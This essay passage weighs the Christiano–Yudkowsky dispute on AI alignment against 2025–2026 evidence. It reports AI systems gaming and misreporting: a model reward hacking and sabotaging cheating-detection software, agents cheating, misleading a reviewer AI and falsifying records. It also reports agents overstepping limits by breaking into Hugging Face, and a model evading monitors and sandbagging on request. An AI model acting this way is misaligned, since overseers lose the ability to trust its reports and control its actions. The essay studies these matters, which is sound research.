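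The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In one test, they asked it to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, and it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. After ordinary preference training, the model behaved well in chat-like conversations but still often misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Most of the preference training consisted of conversations, so the good behaviour did not transfer from one kind of task to another, even within a single model.

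Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced its wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though it cheated almost every time. The researchers suggested that the model no longer associated cheating with being a bad actor in general.

Christiano's supporters can point out that a laboratory found a dangerous side effect in a model it could study, and found an easy fix. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that preference training had hidden the problem during ordinary conversation, where people are most likely to look, and that the fix depended on a fact about how models generalise that no theory had predicted. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it.

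### Automated researchers

Chen and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether AI could find remedies by itself for ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, and tried them out for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, the agents trained a model with 2–7 billion weights for about 30 minutes.

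The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each test:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when the scores are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three tests would score about 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. They also kept one test hidden from the agents.

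In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untreated model on the hidden test. The methods that the researchers selected for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced the failure in conversations that another AI invented to provoke it. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the automated researchers, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

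Methods that the agents developed against only one test didn't generalise, while those that had to pass several did, which suggests that developers can improve transfer by varying their tests. It is also encouraging that 74% of the methods used text the small model had written itself, without a stronger model to imitate, because developers training the world's most capable system won't have a stronger, already aligned model to copy.

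The phrase "preserving general capability" understates the loss of ability. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost ability could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how the cheating model of 2025 went wrong.

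A factor of 4.7 is also a small step, given that GPT-3 had more than 200 times as many weights as the version of GPT-2 in the 2019 preference experiment. The study's most realistic test used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a broad test of alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The early version had received some alignment training before the experiment started.

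In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is closer to the problem people would face with a superhuman system. The agents did better than human researchers. But the experimenters could still measure how well each method worked, while people training a real superhuman system might not know which answers were right.

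Some of Chen and colleagues' agents cheated too. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that repeated a test in the hope of a lucky score. Eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods reported came from these attempts, but the researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### The break-in and the harder-to-read model

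In July 2026 a much larger group of agents did try to hide what they were doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them apart. Some tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave one another messages.

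About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. The investigators examined roughly 1,300 records and found that about 7% contained small falsifications, which agents had made while testing ways to disguise their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

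In 2016 nobody could study the kind of concealment that worried Taylor's group. Investigators have since found at least 96 records of agents trying out ways to conceal things. Christiano's side expected this, and it happened while people could still stop it. However, these agents came from one of the world's leading laboratories, and whatever training they'd had in respecting limits failed when hundreds of them worked together on impossible tasks. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A method that works on one agent may therefore fail on a thousand copies of it, even if the model is no more capable.

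Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

OpenAI responded partly by building a new test, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement reports 0% for the newer model, a large improvement in a serious failure within two months. But OpenAI designed the test with a known incident in mind, and a result of zero does not rule out failures. A model that passes 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as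 about 3%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often. The overview also says that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Developers look for signs of trouble in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out, but Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on purpose without being noticed, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested.

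These two findings are hard to interpret together because a fall in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the monitors are getting worse. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and monitors flag 90% of the cases, or 9 in total. If a newer model misbehaves just as often but monitors flag only 45% of the cases, it gets 4.5 flags and looks twice as safe. OpenAI's monitors also look at what the model does, so their detection rate probably fell much less than in this example. Most of the evidence of evasion also comes from tests in which people told Astra to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

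OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its written reasoning. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a paper in 2025 that called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile". The method had worked well on one generation of models but became less reliable on the next, even though people used it the same way.

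### The dispute of 2022

People could still switch off every system described so far, but *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is about systems that they couldn't. It gives 43 reasons to expect a powerful AGI to kill everyone. One is that developers can't make such a system safe by training alone, because it will eventually face dangerous situations that its training didn't cover. Developers can't practice on those situations, since a failure in one might leave nobody to learn from it.

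Yudkowsky thought human scientists could solve every problem on the list, which MIRI also published, if they had a hundred years and as many attempts as they liked. He compared the present to the early decades of neural networks, when researchers passed the numbers between layers through a complicated curve called a sigmoid. It took decades for a simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to become popular. He expected simple, reliable solutions to alignment to take just as long to arrive, so people would have to use more complicated and less reliable ones on what he called the "first critical try".

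In the same year Soares explained why good behaviour might not keep up with ability. Methods of reasoning that work in one area often work in many others, and people can correct bad ones by seeing their results. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that nothing similar corrects a wrong goal. He therefore expected that an AI might at some point take what he called a sharp left turn, in which its abilities would spread quickly to many new areas but the effects of its alignment training would not.

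Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, and that systems capable of this could plausibly exist soon. But he expected people to learn a great deal about alignment by experiment before then. He also doubted that an AI would hide its abilities until it had a chance to act, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which would weed out any that held back. He thought that AI able to double the speed of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research.

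Kosoy answered each of these points. She thought experiments teach much more when a theory explains how to extend their results, and that alignment research lacks one. If developers trained a system in an area with plenty of data and then used it where data are scarce, it could fail on purpose there, and no training would correct it. She also thought it might be easier to define success precisely in AI research than in alignment research, so automation could help AI research much more.

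Recent evidence gives her last point some support. Chen's automated researchers succeeded with failures that somebody had already turned into tests, and the study gives this as a reason why alignment might improve more slowly than ability. Yudkowsky went further than Kosoy in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He argued that any AI good enough to make real progress on alignment would already be dangerous, because the work requires such powerful thinking. Today's far less powerful systems have found useful fixes for small models, but he had different problems in mind.

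Shah thought safety methods only need to work until AI can help find better ones. Many of them raise the level of intelligence at which a failure would become fatal. This argument is strong if AI progress is gradual, but it gets weaker the faster AI improves, because each method is then useful for less time.

Kosoy has a simple model of how gradual progress could suddenly speed up. Christiano had described AI progress with a curve on which growth is proportional to the square of the current level, because better AI helps to improve AI. Kosoy suggests that there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself. The second starts lower but grows faster for any given level. With invented numbers, where t is the time in years:

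ordinary AI = 1 ÷ (20 − t)

self-improving AI = 1 ÷ (5 × (10 − t))

The ordinary kind starts at a level of 0.05 and the other kind at 0.02. The curves meet after seven and a half years, at 0.08. Anyone watching only the higher curve would have seen smooth growth up to that point and expected it to become explosive in another twelve and a half years. Instead, progress becomes five times as fast, and the explosion is two and a half years away. The level of ability never jumps, but developers would have much less time than they had expected to test their methods on systems close to the dangerous kind.

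### How predictable is training?

Much of this dispute depends on how predictable the results of training are. Kosoy points out that nobody fully understands how deep networks generalise. Some networks memorise their examples and start to get new ones right only after a great deal more training. Changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make a network misidentify it. She thinks such surprises are more likely to hurt than help, just as a rocket whose designers have overlooked something is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel.

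In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. One critic of the book replied that deep learning is surprisingly regular. In 2018 Felix Draxler and colleagues showed that networks from separate training runs can be joined by a path of networks that all perform well. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues found that separately trained networks can represent information so similarly that one can use another's representations without further training. The critic also thought that if the results were unpredictable, it would be hard to explain why preference training works at all.

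A defender of the book thought the burden of proof lay on the developers, as it does in computer security, where a system isn't assumed to be safe just because nobody has broken into it yet. Developers would have to show they knew which data would produce the motives they wanted, and the defender didn't think they had begun to. The critic didn't claim that anyone could align a superintelligence, and expected the danger to grow as AI gets more of its ability from reinforcement learning and less from human writing.

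The critic is right that "chaotic" is a poor description of current training, but training can follow regular patterns and still produce bad motives. The researchers could reproduce and reduce the problem in the 2025 model that cheated, so the process was predictable, but they only understood it after the model had gone wrong.

### What would favour either side

In an early exchange with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that nobody might be able to test their disagreement before it mattered most. Before then, the most useful experiment would be to apply a safety method that works on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next generation, in situations its inventors didn't plan for. If failures stayed rare over several large increases in ability, including after long reinforcement learning on other tasks, that would support Christiano's view. It would count against his view if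 each generation needed a new fix, or if the old fixes only moved the failures to places where people were less likely to look.

Checking a model's motives requires a different test. One team could secretly train a model to have a harmful goal and to hide it, and a second team could try to find the goal without relying on the model's written reasoning. If the second team kept succeeding as models grew more capable, that would be some reason to trust its tools on models whose goals nobody had planted. If the tools stopped working at some level of capability, developers would know not to rely on them for more capable models.

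Real incidents can help too, if investigators can find the cause. Wijk and colleagues had to leave aside how the agents' behaviour developed in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants future investigators to ask, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause. If misbehaviour usually builds up gradually and disappears when developers change the training that produced it, that is evidence for learning by trial and error, whereas sudden misbehaviour with no traceable cause would be evidence for Soares's view.

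Failure in such tests would be more conclusive than success. A method that fails on a model people can control is unlikely to work on one they can't, but a method that works on every controllable model may still fail on a system with a real chance of overpowering them. Supporters of Christiano's view can narrow this gap by testing systems progressively closer to that point, though a failed test becomes more dangerous with each step.
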